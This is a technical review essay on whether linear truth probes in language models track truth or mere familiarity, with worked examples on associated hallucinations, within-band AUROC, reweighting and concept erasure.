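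Haller and colleagues checked perplexity against Dolma, OLMo's public training data. They counted how often each run of six tokens in a statement appears there and averaged the counts. Across 12 versions of one dataset, the average count had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity. With so few data points, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and −0.9, and the result doesn't show that perplexity reflects training frequency for single statements. AUROC also fell when they used the counts in place of perplexity.

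Translation was an exception to the pattern. It barely changed perplexity, yet it reduced the AUROC more than typos did. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the two activation probes, although P(True) got worse. Levinstein and Herrmann, by contrast, found that probes fell below chance on negated statements. They tested probes trained on ordinary statements, whereas Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version. The model's activations still separated true from false negated statements, but not along the direction used by the probes trained on ordinary statements.

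Because the study retrains its probes, it measures whether any probe of a given kind could separate the statements. That is usually easier than getting an existing probe to carry over, so a deployed probe would probably do worse on reworded text than these results suggest.

The study also doesn't vary how rare a fact is. Adding three typos to "Casablanca is in Morocco" makes the wording unfamiliar, but the fact itself is just as common in the training data. So the findings show that probes depend on how familiar the wording is, but don't show whether probes fail on rare facts in ordinary wording.

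Rare subjects can also make the text itself less familiar. *TailNLG* (2026) found higher perplexity for obscure entities than for well-known ones, so using the same template for every frequency band doesn't fully equalize perplexity. One control is to add typos to statements about well-known entities until their perplexity matches that of statements about obscure ones. If the probe's AUROC falls as much on the misspelled statements as on the rare ones, unfamiliar text alone may explain the drop.

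This problem also affects facts that pass a knowledge check. Haller and colleagues repeated their MMLU analysis using only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The AUROC was higher than for the full set at every step, but it fell about as fast (−0.67 against −0.53 for the neural-network probe). The knowledge check and the probe's statements should therefore both use plain wording in the same language.

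Haller and colleagues also tested whether the model's truth signal is more robust for topics that its training data cover well, and found that it wasn't across 57 MMLU topics. US history questions had a low perplexity of 6.3 but a steep slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering questions had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. They conclude that more training data on a topic may do little to make the signal more robust.

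That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The AUROC for electrical engineering started at 0.64, so it had little room to fall. The five topics with the steepest slopes (professional medicine, professional law, and European, US and world history) also have the longest questions, and longer texts tend to have lower perplexity because each word has more context. Question length could therefore produce much of the pattern. Perplexity and counts of six-token runs also don't measure how often the training data state the facts in question.

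### Why a linear probe might fail on rare facts

Merullo and colleagues study fact frequency itself. For each type of fact, they fit the linear function introduced earlier, which they call a linear relational embedding.

Take "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should complete with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer and $o$ the activation at the end of the prompt in the last layer, from which the model predicts the next word. The model computes $o = F(s, c)$, where $F$ is a complicated function and $c$ is the rest of the prompt. Near any given subject, a linear function approximates $F$:

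$$o \approx W s + b.$$

$W$ is the matrix of derivatives $\partial F/\partial s$, averaged over eight example subjects. Each entry in the matrix of derivatives is the rate at which one number in $o$ changes with one number in $s$. The offset $b$ is $F(s,c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}s$, averaged over the same examples. Each example prompt also contains other solved cases, such as another musician and instrument. $W$ computed this way is usually too small, so Merullo and colleagues multiply it by a constant chosen for each relation.

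They judged the result mainly by causality, which is how often an edit computed from the linear function switches the model's prediction as intended. For example, an edit might change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model predicts "guitar". The 0.82 correlation with pair counts reported earlier is for causality. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once a relation's count passed a threshold of about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 4,000 for OLMo-1B, and 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The OLMo models reached that level whenever the count passed the threshold, even early in training. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear functions, so passing it makes linearity reliable but isn't required.

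The regression described earlier estimates an object's training count from these measurements. It improved less over guessing when estimating how often a subject and object occur together, which is the count that matters for fact frequency. For GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 76% of pairs, compared with 57% for always guessing the average. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 68% and 67%.

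These results suggest a reason why a linear truth probe might fail on rare facts. In the toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues, the truth signal comes from comparing the attribute the network recalls for a subject with the attribute in the sentence. The two enter the activation with opposite signs. If they are the same, they cancel, and the activation vector is shorter for true statements than for false ones. A normalization step then turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can read. The gap in squared length is

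$$2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2,$$

where $\beta_1$ is the strength with which the network recalls the attribute from the subject and $\beta_2$ the strength with which it subtracts the stated one. The $\alpha$ terms do the same in the other direction, with $\alpha_2$ as the strength of recalling the subject from the attribute. If recall were half as strong in both directions for a rare fact, the gap would be half as large. The paper doesn't test this, since every subject in its toy data is equally common.

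If full-size models work similarly, weak or non-linear recall could mean that a rare fact has no truth signal at the layer the probe reads, or has one in a different direction. A probe trained on famous facts would then miss it, even though the model can answer the question in some other way. The rare-true test would give the result in the third row of the score table, an AUROC near 0.5 on rare facts that passed the knowledge check.

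The argument has gaps. Merullo and colleagues didn't test truth probes. They make no causal claims, since that would require retraining models on altered data. Their thresholds are averages over relations, so a single fact with fewer than 1,000 mentions may still have a good linear representation. A model might also recall an attribute non-linearly and still compare it with the sentence along one linear direction.

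The relation between stars and constellations would be a good test case. OLMo-7B was 84% accurate on it, but the linear function for the relation had a causality score of only 44%, so the model apparently has much of the knowledge without representing it linearly. If a truth probe worked on other facts but failed on statements like "Arcturus is in Boötes", that would support the explanation that the probe fails because the linear representation is missing. However, there are few constellations to choose from, so some of the 84% may be lucky guesses. The knowledge check would therefore have to make the model choose between plausible constellations for each star.

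## Testing with confident falsehoods about famous subjects

A probe that tracks familiarity will score rare truths too low and falsehoods about famous subjects too high. The second mistake is probably more harmful in a monitor, because it lets through wrong answers on the subjects people ask about most.

"Casablanca is in Niger" is a weak test of whether a probe tracks truth. Casablanca is famous, but the two names rarely appear together, so a probe that tracks fact frequency would also score the sentence low. A harder test uses a falsehood that pairs the subject with something the model strongly associates with it. Language models produce such falsehoods without prompting, and *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (October 2025, revised 2026) examines them closely.

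The study calls these errors associated hallucinations and contrasts them with unassociated hallucinations, where the answer doesn't depend on anything the model has learned about the subject. If a model claims that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the error is associated, because Obama's name often appears with Chicago. If it claims that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is simply guessing. (The study's example of a true statement built on the first association is that Obama studied in Chicago. He actually studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago, so the example is itself an associated error.)

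### Sorting errors by blocking attention

The researchers took 12,293 facts from Wikidata and turned each into a prompt such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They asked only for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, since each of these has one checkable answer that is hard to guess. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed each prompt with their most probable answer. A program compared each answer with Wikidata, and another language model judged the cases where the program found no match.

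These models retrieve facts much as Gemma 2 does, with attention heads copying information from the name to the last token of the prompt. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention to the name's tokens, ran the prompt again, and measured how much the prediction changed. If $P$ is the original probability distribution over the next token, $Q$ is the distribution with attention blocked, and $M$ is the average of the two, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

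$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 when blocking changes nothing and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, it is 0.37 if blocking cuts the favourite's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and about 0.001 if the cut is from 0.55 to 0.50.

The cut-off was the average divergence among the correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated.

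| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of all errors | 16% | 14% |

If a model strongly prefers one answer, that answer's probability can fall further when attention to the name is removed. The procedure therefore probably selects for confidence as well as reliance on the subject, which suits a test of confident falsehoods.

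### What the errors look like inside the model

In LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors resemble correct answers at each stage of retrieval. The activations on the name's tokens have about the same norm for associated errors as for correct answers. The norm is smaller for unassociated errors, at about 95% of the correct-answer value in layers 10 to 15. The middle layers also copy less information from the name to the last token when the error is unassociated.

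As a result, activations at the last token differ between the two kinds of error. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between two prompts' last-token activations (1 means they point the same way) is about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. It is about 0.5 among unassociated errors, probably because the prompts' shared wording dominates when little information about the person reaches the last token. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 0 when two groups overlap completely and 1 when they are perfectly separate, was 0.40 between unassociated errors and correct answers, and 0.002 between associated errors and correct answers.

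Some of this follows from the sorting procedure, which selected errors for a strong effect of attention. The study's better evidence comes from a separate intervention. Corrupting the activations at the name and at the last token also changed the predictions strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

The researchers also divided the people into three bands by monthly Wikipedia page views. The first section gave some of these figures for LLaMA-3-8B, and the full comparison shows how the mix of errors changes with fame:

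| Questions | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Highest band | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |
| All | 29% | 11% | 60% | 16% |

The researchers conclude that associated errors arise mainly with popular subjects, and these errors are far more common in the highest band than in the lowest. However, there are about 27 associated errors for every 100 correct answers in the highest band, about 20 in the lowest and 40 overall, so the middle band must have more than 40 if the three bands cover all the questions. A model may be most likely to mix up facts about people it has learned only a little about. Anthropic describes a known-entity feature in Claude that suppresses refusals for names the model merely recognizes, which would predict the same pattern. A test with confident falsehoods should therefore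 include moderately well-known subjects as well as the most famous ones.

### How well detectors find each kind of error

For each kind of error, the researchers trained new probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. One probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt in the final layer, another read the activation at the end of the person's name, and a third read the attention weights from the last token to the name. They also tested the probability of the answer and the subject's page views as single-number predictors, neither of which requires access to activations.

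| Detector (LLaMA-3-8B) | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Subject probe | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views alone | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five detectors are good at finding unassociated errors and much worse at finding associated ones. Page views do no better than chance on associated errors, so the subject's fame can't separate these errors from correct answers. The researchers also sampled five answers to each question and scored how well they agreed, but this method had the same weakness, with an AUROC of 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

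Mistral-7B gave a similar result, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the last-token probe. The paper's two tables differ on some other Mistral figures. For example, page views score 0.52 on associated errors in one table and 0.57 in the other.

The researchers then tried to teach LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 errors paired with refusals and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors.

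The model that had learned to refuse unassociated errors was no more likely to refuse an associated error (28%) than a question it could answer (29.5%). The signal it had learned to use was either absent from associated errors or equally common among correct answers. Refusal training changes the model's weights, so the result doesn't transfer directly to probes, but a probe trained mostly on unassociated errors could fail in the same way.

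### How one overall score can hide the problem

Most test sets mix the two kinds of error, and a single AUROC for the mixture can look good even if the probe is poor at finding associated errors. If a fraction $w$ of the errors are associated, the overall figure for a fixed probe is

$$\text{AUROC} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{assoc}} + (1-w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{unassoc}}.$$

Using the last-token scores of 0.69 and 0.93:

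| Associated share of errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|
| 16%, as in all the LLaMA questions | 0.89 |
| 29%, as in the most popular band | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A developer who saw only the 0.89 would have little reason to suspect a weakness. Page views alone would reach 0.81 on the same mixture, so the familiarity-only baseline would show that most of the score can be reached without reading any activations, but not how badly the probe does on associated errors.

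These figures are illustrative, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each kind of error and no single probe has both scores. The natural mixture has five unassociated errors for each associated one, so a probe trained on it might learn little about associated errors. If it were no better than chance on those but scored 0.93 on the rest, its overall AUROC would be 0.86. The researchers reported an AUROC of about 0.8 for a probe trained on both kinds together. Their wording suggests that this may be the score on unassociated errors alone, in which case the overall AUROC would be lower.

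### Do the activations reflect recall or truth?

The researchers conclude from these results that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true. Page views are good evidence for part of this claim, because they separate unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes do, even though they weren't used to sort the errors. The claim also fits earlier work by Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), who trained probes in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* to predict whether a model knew the answer to a question from the question's last token, before the model had answered. Their best accuracy was above 85% in most setups.

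The stronger claim, that activations contain little information about truth, is harder to defend. On associated errors, the last-token probe scored 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), while page views scored 0.48. The probe outperforms page views by more on associated errors (0.21) than on unassociated ones (0.06). The activations must therefore contain some signal other than fame, and truth is one candidate.

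However, the selection of errors introduces another confound. The researchers kept only errors that relied on the subject more than the average correct answer did, but they kept all correct answers, however weakly they relied on it. Suppose that half of the correct answers fall above the cut-off, and that associated errors are spread like that upper half. A score that measured only reliance on the subject would then rank a correct answer above an associated error 25% of the time. A probe trained on these two groups could learn to treat stronger reliance as evidence of error and reach an AUROC of 0.75 with no information about truth.

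So the selection could explain the whole 0.69. It probably doesn't, because the attention probe, which reads the quantity closest to the one used for selection, reached only 0.58. A fair comparison would keep only the correct answers above the same cut-off.

The position of the probe also matters. The last-token probe reads the end of the prompt, before the model has written its answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared positions on TriviaQA questions and found the strongest signal at the answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rose less, from 0.77 at the end of the question to 0.83 at the answer. A probe at the answer tokens might therefore do better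 on associated errors than 0.69, but neither study tested this.

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to pick one. The probe's choice was much more accurate than the model's usual answer, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases, on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. All 30 answers concern the same subject, so the subject's familiarity can't explain the gain. The model also assigns the highest probability to its usual wrong answer, so the probe wasn't just picking the most probable answer. This is some of the best evidence that activations contain more than recall.

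The probe can pick the right answer only if that answer appears among the samples. Errors where the model never produces the right answer may contain no signal that the probe could use to identify it.

Another result from Orgad and colleagues bears only indirectly on the recall account. They trained probes on the model's activations to recognize different types of error, with each probe separating one type from all other questions, including those with other errors. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions where the model gave many different answers, and 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where it consistently gave the same wrong answer. Consistent errors were therefore hard to distinguish from everything else, but these scores don't measure how well a probe separates consistent errors from correct answers.

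### Changing the strength of the association

The studies so far compare errors that a model happened to make. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, controlled the associations in the training data. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small language models from scratch on descriptions of half of them. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise they drew the attribute at random. They varied only $\rho$, so any change in the detectors' performance came from the strength of the link between surname and attribute.

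Some detectors, including a linear probe, worked well at $\rho = 0$, but most failed at $\rho = 0.9$. The same happened when Wang and colleagues continued training an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on these profiles. Refusal training also became less effective as the link grew stronger, and increasing the model size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters didn't help.

In ordinary language models they couldn't set the strength of an association, so they estimated it from Wikipedia. For each question in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they divided the number of articles that mention the entities of both the question and the model's answer by the number that mention either. As this ratio rose, every detector got worse at finding the errors of GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. On the 20% of questions with the highest ratios, most detectors were barely better than chance. These models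 are newer and larger than those in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, so the effect is less likely to be specific to small models from 2024.

The controlled experiment also shows that a familiar surname is enough to produce a confident falsehood, even when the person isn't famous. The person's page views wouldn't reveal the problem. But the experiment can't show that probes miss a truth signal that the model has. If a surname predicts the birth city 90% of the time, the model's best guess for an unfamiliar person with that surname is the usual city. If that person is an exception, the model's activations can't reflect this because the model never learned where the person was born.

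### Errors a model makes despite knowing the answer

Testing whether a probe misses information about truth that the model has requires errors on questions the model can answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, asked them again with an added introduction, such as one in the voice of a child working on a school project, and kept the wrong answers.

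They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. The cut-off for "certain" was the value that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors counted as certain, even though the model had answered the plain question correctly each time. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more.

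*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended this to more natural prompts. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to "Arctic fox" when the prompt included an instruction to be truthful and accurate. Across models and prompts, models made such errors on 3% to 14% of the questions they knew the answers to, and were certain in 9% to 43% of those cases. The high-certainty errors recurred across different prompts more often than a random sample of errors, so they aren't just noise.

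The follow-up compared ways to catch these errors. Methods based on certainty did well on errors overall but much worse on high-certainty ones. A linear probe at layer 15 did almost as well on high-certainty errors as on errors overall. Training the probe on more high-certainty examples improved it further, by one to five percentage points over existing methods.

This comparison is evidence against the view that activations reflect only recall. The model had learned the answers to all the questions, including those it got wrong, so a probe that detected only whether it had learned about the subject would have had little basis for separating right answers from wrong ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some learned answers are easier to disrupt than others, and the probe may detect how easily an answer is disrupted rather than whether it is false. The errors also depend on the wording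 that produced them and need not involve a strong false association.

Newer models make errors of this kind too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists, and separately asked for the fact about each scientist that decides the choice. One Claude configuration answered both separate questions correctly 76% of the time, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These errors made up 61% of all its wrong choices.

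### When the model believes the falsehood

Here, a model believes a claim if it consistently treats the claim as true across wordings and tasks. Suppose a model's pretraining data mentions a scientist's work in Paris so often that the model treats Paris as her birthplace. It answers "Paris" however the question is worded, and rates Paris above the true city when it has to choose. A probe that tracks the model's beliefs should score "born in Paris" high, and that score would be a correct measure of belief even though the claim is false.

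This objection applies to the 0.69 figure. The researchers labelled answers against Wikidata and never tested whether the model could have answered correctly where it made associated errors. The model may believe some of those wrong answers, and no probe can extract a correct answer that the model never learned. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out errors of this kind, so a probe's success on their data doesn't show how well it would do on falsehoods the model believes.

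Whether the objection excuses a probe depends on what the probe is for. A probe meant to catch a model lying should track belief, since a sincere mistake isn't a lie. But if the goal is to flag false answers for users, it doesn't help to know that the model believes them. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) makes a similar point about errors that come from wrong knowledge. The model can remain confident and consistent, so the most direct way to detect these errors is to compare the answer with outside evidence.

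Rewording a question helps distinguish a model's beliefs from its guesses. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that persist across prompts from errors that come and go. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, persisted. Errors on a medical question set varied much more, as one would expect from guesses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies a stricter test and counts the model as knowing an answer if any rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces it.

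When asked to judge a claim, models seem to recognize falsehoods about famous subjects more often than falsehoods about obscure ones. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), the share of false sentences that a model caught rose with the combined page views of the subject and object, with a correlation of 0.57 across 20 groups of sentences. The correlation is probably weaker for single sentences, but the result suggests that models have the knowledge to reject many falsehoods about famous subjects, and a truth probe should use that knowledge.

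### Building a fair version of the test

The test can start with questions about moderately and very well-known people, using relations where a wrong answer is easily confused with the right one, such as birthplace and city of work. The researcher samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions where the model mostly gives the same wrong answer. Blocking attention to the subject then confirms which of these errors depend on the subject. In LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors made up 11% of the answers, so collecting 200 would take about 1,750 questions.

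The correct answers should come from the same relations and popularity bands as the false ones, be equally consistent, and pass the same attention cut-off. A familiarity-only baseline should then score close to 0.5. If it doesn't, the two groups still differ in fame.

The researcher also has to sort the errors by whether the model knows the truth. One way is to ask the model, in several wordings, to choose between its own wrong answer and the right one. If it reliably chooses the right answer, it made the error despite knowing the truth, and if it reliably chooses the wrong one, it probably believes it. As with rare facts, this check should use the model's output and not a probe.

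The researcher then runs the existing probe on all the answers, without retraining it, and reports a separate AUROC for each group. A probe that works on errors made despite knowledge but has an AUROC of about 0.5 on believed falsehoods is tracking belief. If its AUROC is about 0.5 on both groups but high on unassociated errors, it is tracking recall, and adding more unassociated errors to the test set would only inflate its overall AUROC.

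## Separating truth from familiarity in a probe that fails

A probe that scores rare truths too low or famous falsehoods too high may still have a usable truth signal. The easiest remedies need only the scores the probe has already produced. The harder ones need new training data or changes to the model's activations, and each can mislead the researcher who applies it.

### A worked audit

Suppose a probe's scores run from 0 to 1, and a researcher tests it on the four kinds of item. These averages are invented:

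| Subject | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rare | 0.5 | 0.2 |

On average, true statements score 0.3 higher than false ones in both rows, so the probe ranks them correctly within each row. But famous statements also score 0.4 higher than rare ones in both columns, so a single cut-off at 0.55, the midpoint of the four averages, accepts the typical famous falsehood and rejects the typical rare truth. Any other single cut-off makes at least one of these errors.

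If the scores for each kind of item are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the AUROC is 0.98 for items about famous subjects and 0.98 for items about rare ones. On the invented data from the first section, where 80% of the true items and 20% of the false ones are about famous subjects, the overall AUROC is 0.96. At a cut-off of 0.55, the probe labels 69% of the false items about famous subjects as true and 69% of the true items about rare subjects as false. Its accuracy is still 86% because those two kinds of item make up only a fifth of the data.

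Using a separate cut-off for each group fixes this probe. With cut-offs of 0.75 for famous subjects and 0.35 for rare ones, it classifies 93% of each kind of claim correctly. Setting the cut-offs requires labelled true and false claims from both groups, and applying them requires a way to tell which group a new claim belongs to.

A second hypothetical probe gives average scores of 0.75 for famous items and 0.35 for rare ones, whether the items are true or false. Its overall AUROC on the same data is 0.80, which many developers would find encouraging. Setting a separate cut-off for each group would not help, because true and false items have the same scores within each group. Subtracting the effect of familiarity would not help either, because it leaves all four averages at 0.35. A new probe might find a truth signal elsewhere in the activations, but not if the model never learned the facts.

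### Reporting AUROC within familiarity bands

Computing the AUROC separately for each band costs almost nothing, and it distinguishes the two probes above (0.98 against 0.50). To combine the bands into one number, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, weight each by the number of pairs it contains. For a truth probe with familiarity bands $g$, each holding $n_g^+$ true and $n_g^-$ false items, their formula becomes

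$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \sum_g v_g\,\text{AUROC}_g, \qquad v_g = \frac{n_g^+ n_g^-}{\sum_h n_h^+ n_h^-}.$$

They warn that the average can hide a band where the score behaves differently, so the researcher should report every band as well.

The trap is that bands equalize only the measure used to define them. Suppose true familiarity $f$ follows a bell curve, and the model answers correctly when $f$ plus some independent noise is above a midpoint. Set the noise so that a probe reading nothing but $f$ has an AUROC of 0.80, which makes the correlation between $f$ and the noisy total $a = 0.64$. The researcher can't observe $f$ and uses page views, which have a correlation of $\rho$ with it. Among items with exactly median page views, the pure familiarity probe still has an AUROC of

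$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad r = a\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-a^2\rho^2}}.$$

| Correlation of page views with true familiarity | AUROC left over for a pure familiarity probe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |

Even an excellent proxy for familiarity removes only about half of the spurious score, so a within-band AUROC of 0.70 is weak evidence of a truth signal if page views are the only measure. Using several measures helps, but pairing a true and a false statement about each subject helps more. Pairing controls for the subject's familiarity without measuring it, though it does not control for the frequency of the fact.

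### Balancing or reweighting the training data

Retraining on balanced data removes the probe's incentive to use familiarity. The researcher can discard items until every band has equal numbers of true and false ones, or keep them all and give each item the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{label})\,P(\text{band})}{P(\text{label and band})}.$$

In the invented data, the 1,600 famous-true and rare-false items get a weight of 0.625 and the other 400 get 2.5. Famous subjects then have half the weight among true items and half among false items. The difference-of-means probe, which was $a + 0.6b$ for a truth vector $a$ and a familiarity vector $b$, becomes $a$. The weighted data have roughly the precision of 1,280 equally weighted items, while discarding items would leave only 800.

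If the new probe does well in every band on subjects it hasn't seen, the activations contain something that separates true from false claims about similarly familiar subjects, but that something may not be truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers per question from four chat models and kept one right and one wrong answer to each question, so the question's familiarity couldn't predict the label. Lu then asked the model whether each answer was correct, and compared the wrong answers it judged correct with the right answers it judged wrong.

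Lu's probe was the mean activation for right answers minus the mean for wrong ones. Lu fitted it on maths questions and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probe ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.87. The probe followed the model's judgement even though it was trained only on correctness, with question familiarity balanced. Lu suggests that this judgement may draw on familiarity and fluency, but the experiments don't separate these from other cues. Lu also kept only judgements the model made with high confidence, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

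Filtering can undo the balancing. Suppose a researcher starts with 500 statements of each of the four kinds and keeps only those that the model judges correctly. If the model tends to accept familiar claims, the result might look like this:

| Kind | Share judged correctly | Statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| Famous-true | 95% | 475 |
| Famous-false | 60% | 300 |
| Rare-true | 40% | 200 |
| Rare-false | 90% | 450 |

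Fame had an AUROC of 0.50 before the filter and 0.65 after it. A knowledge check should therefore keep or drop the true and false statements about a subject together.

### Adding familiarity as a covariate

A covariate is an extra variable that a researcher puts into a regression so that the main variable doesn't get credit for its effect. With $s$ as the probe's score and $f$ as a familiarity measure, the regression is

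$$P(\text{true}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 f).$$

If $\beta_1$ is clearly positive, the score helps to predict truth beyond what $f$ does, though perhaps only by measuring familiarity more finely.

The regression also learns that claims about famous subjects are more often true in its training data. When it is fitted to the worked audit's scores on the imbalanced data, its cut-offs are about 0.70 for famous subjects and 0.40 for rare ones, instead of 0.75 and 0.35. It then accepts 15% of false claims about famous subjects instead of 7%. Fitting it on reweighted data removes this bias.

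A common shortcut is to regress the score on familiarity alone and keep the residual. Lu used this kind of adjustment for answer probability and length, and the difference between the judgement and correctness directions remained. Adjusting for familiarity this way can also remove some of the effect of truth. In the imbalanced data, famous items score 0.84 on average and rare items 0.26. The shortcut subtracts the full difference of 0.58 from famous items, although familiarity accounts for only 0.40. The other 0.18 is there because more of the famous items are true.

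### Adding a third class

Besides "true" and "false", a probe can have a third class for claims about things the model doesn't recognize. The researcher trains this class on claims about made-up names, about which the model can have learned nothing. The probe can then abstain on a true statement about Tiztoutine instead of calling it false. Adding this class can't show that the line between "true" and "false" is unaffected by familiarity, because a falsehood about a familiar place like Casablanca never belongs in the third class.

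### Erasing a familiarity direction

Concept erasure changes the activations themselves so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen property. The standard method comes from *LEACE* (2023), whose name abbreviates "least-squares concept erasure". Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ a label for famous or rare. An activation $x$ becomes

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $^{+}$ marks a pseudoinverse, which acts as an inverse even for matrices that lack one. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between activations and label. The calculation has four steps:

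1. Subtract the average activation, then multiply by $W$, which rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction.
2. Keep only the component along the direction that separates famous from rare items.
3. Multiply by $W^{+}$ to undo the rescaling.
4. Subtract the result from the original activation.

After the edit, famous and rare items have the same average activation. *LEACE* proves that the averages are equal exactly when no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss. Among all linear edits with a constant offset that achieve this, the LEACE formula makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. Projecting out the difference between the two averages also makes them equal, but generally changes the activations more. According to *MidSteer* (2026), removing a direction by steering is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have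 zero mean and equal variance in every direction.

The researcher then trains a new truth probe on activations with the familiarity direction erased. If the probe works in every familiarity band, the truth signal doesn't depend on linearly readable familiarity. If it fails, the researcher has to check where the erased direction came from.

In the imbalanced data, the average famous item differs from the average rare item by $b + 0.6a$, because 80% of famous items are true and only 20% of rare ones. Erasing that direction removes some truth along with familiarity. He and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $\beta$ be the share of famous items that are true minus the share of rare items that are true, here 0.6. After erasure, any linear score that separates true from false by the same gap $d$ in both groups must put famous items $\beta d$ below rare ones. If the gap in the worked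 audit stays at 0.3 and the rare scores don't move, the averages become:

| Subject | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Rare | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The probe is now biased against fame. Regressing the score on familiarity alone gives the same four numbers. With the same scatter as before, the overall AUROC is 0.87, while a clean truth score with a gap of 0.3 would reach 0.98. A researcher who saw the AUROC drop from 0.96 to 0.87 might attribute the whole drop to the probe's reliance on familiarity, even though erasure caused much of it by overcorrecting.

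He and colleagues measured this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays. They tried to erase the signal for a chest tube while keeping the signal for a collapsed lung, which such tubes treat. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After erasure, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. The tube was still detectable among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.61 for a linear classifier and 0.77 when a small neural network was also available.

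Their remedy is to estimate the direction separately within each label. For a truth probe, this means comparing famous truths with rare truths, and famous falsehoods with rare falsehoods. In the invented data, both comparisons give $b$, with no truth mixed in. On the X-rays, this version kept the linear probe at 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable as ordinary erasure did. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, it helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated, and the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

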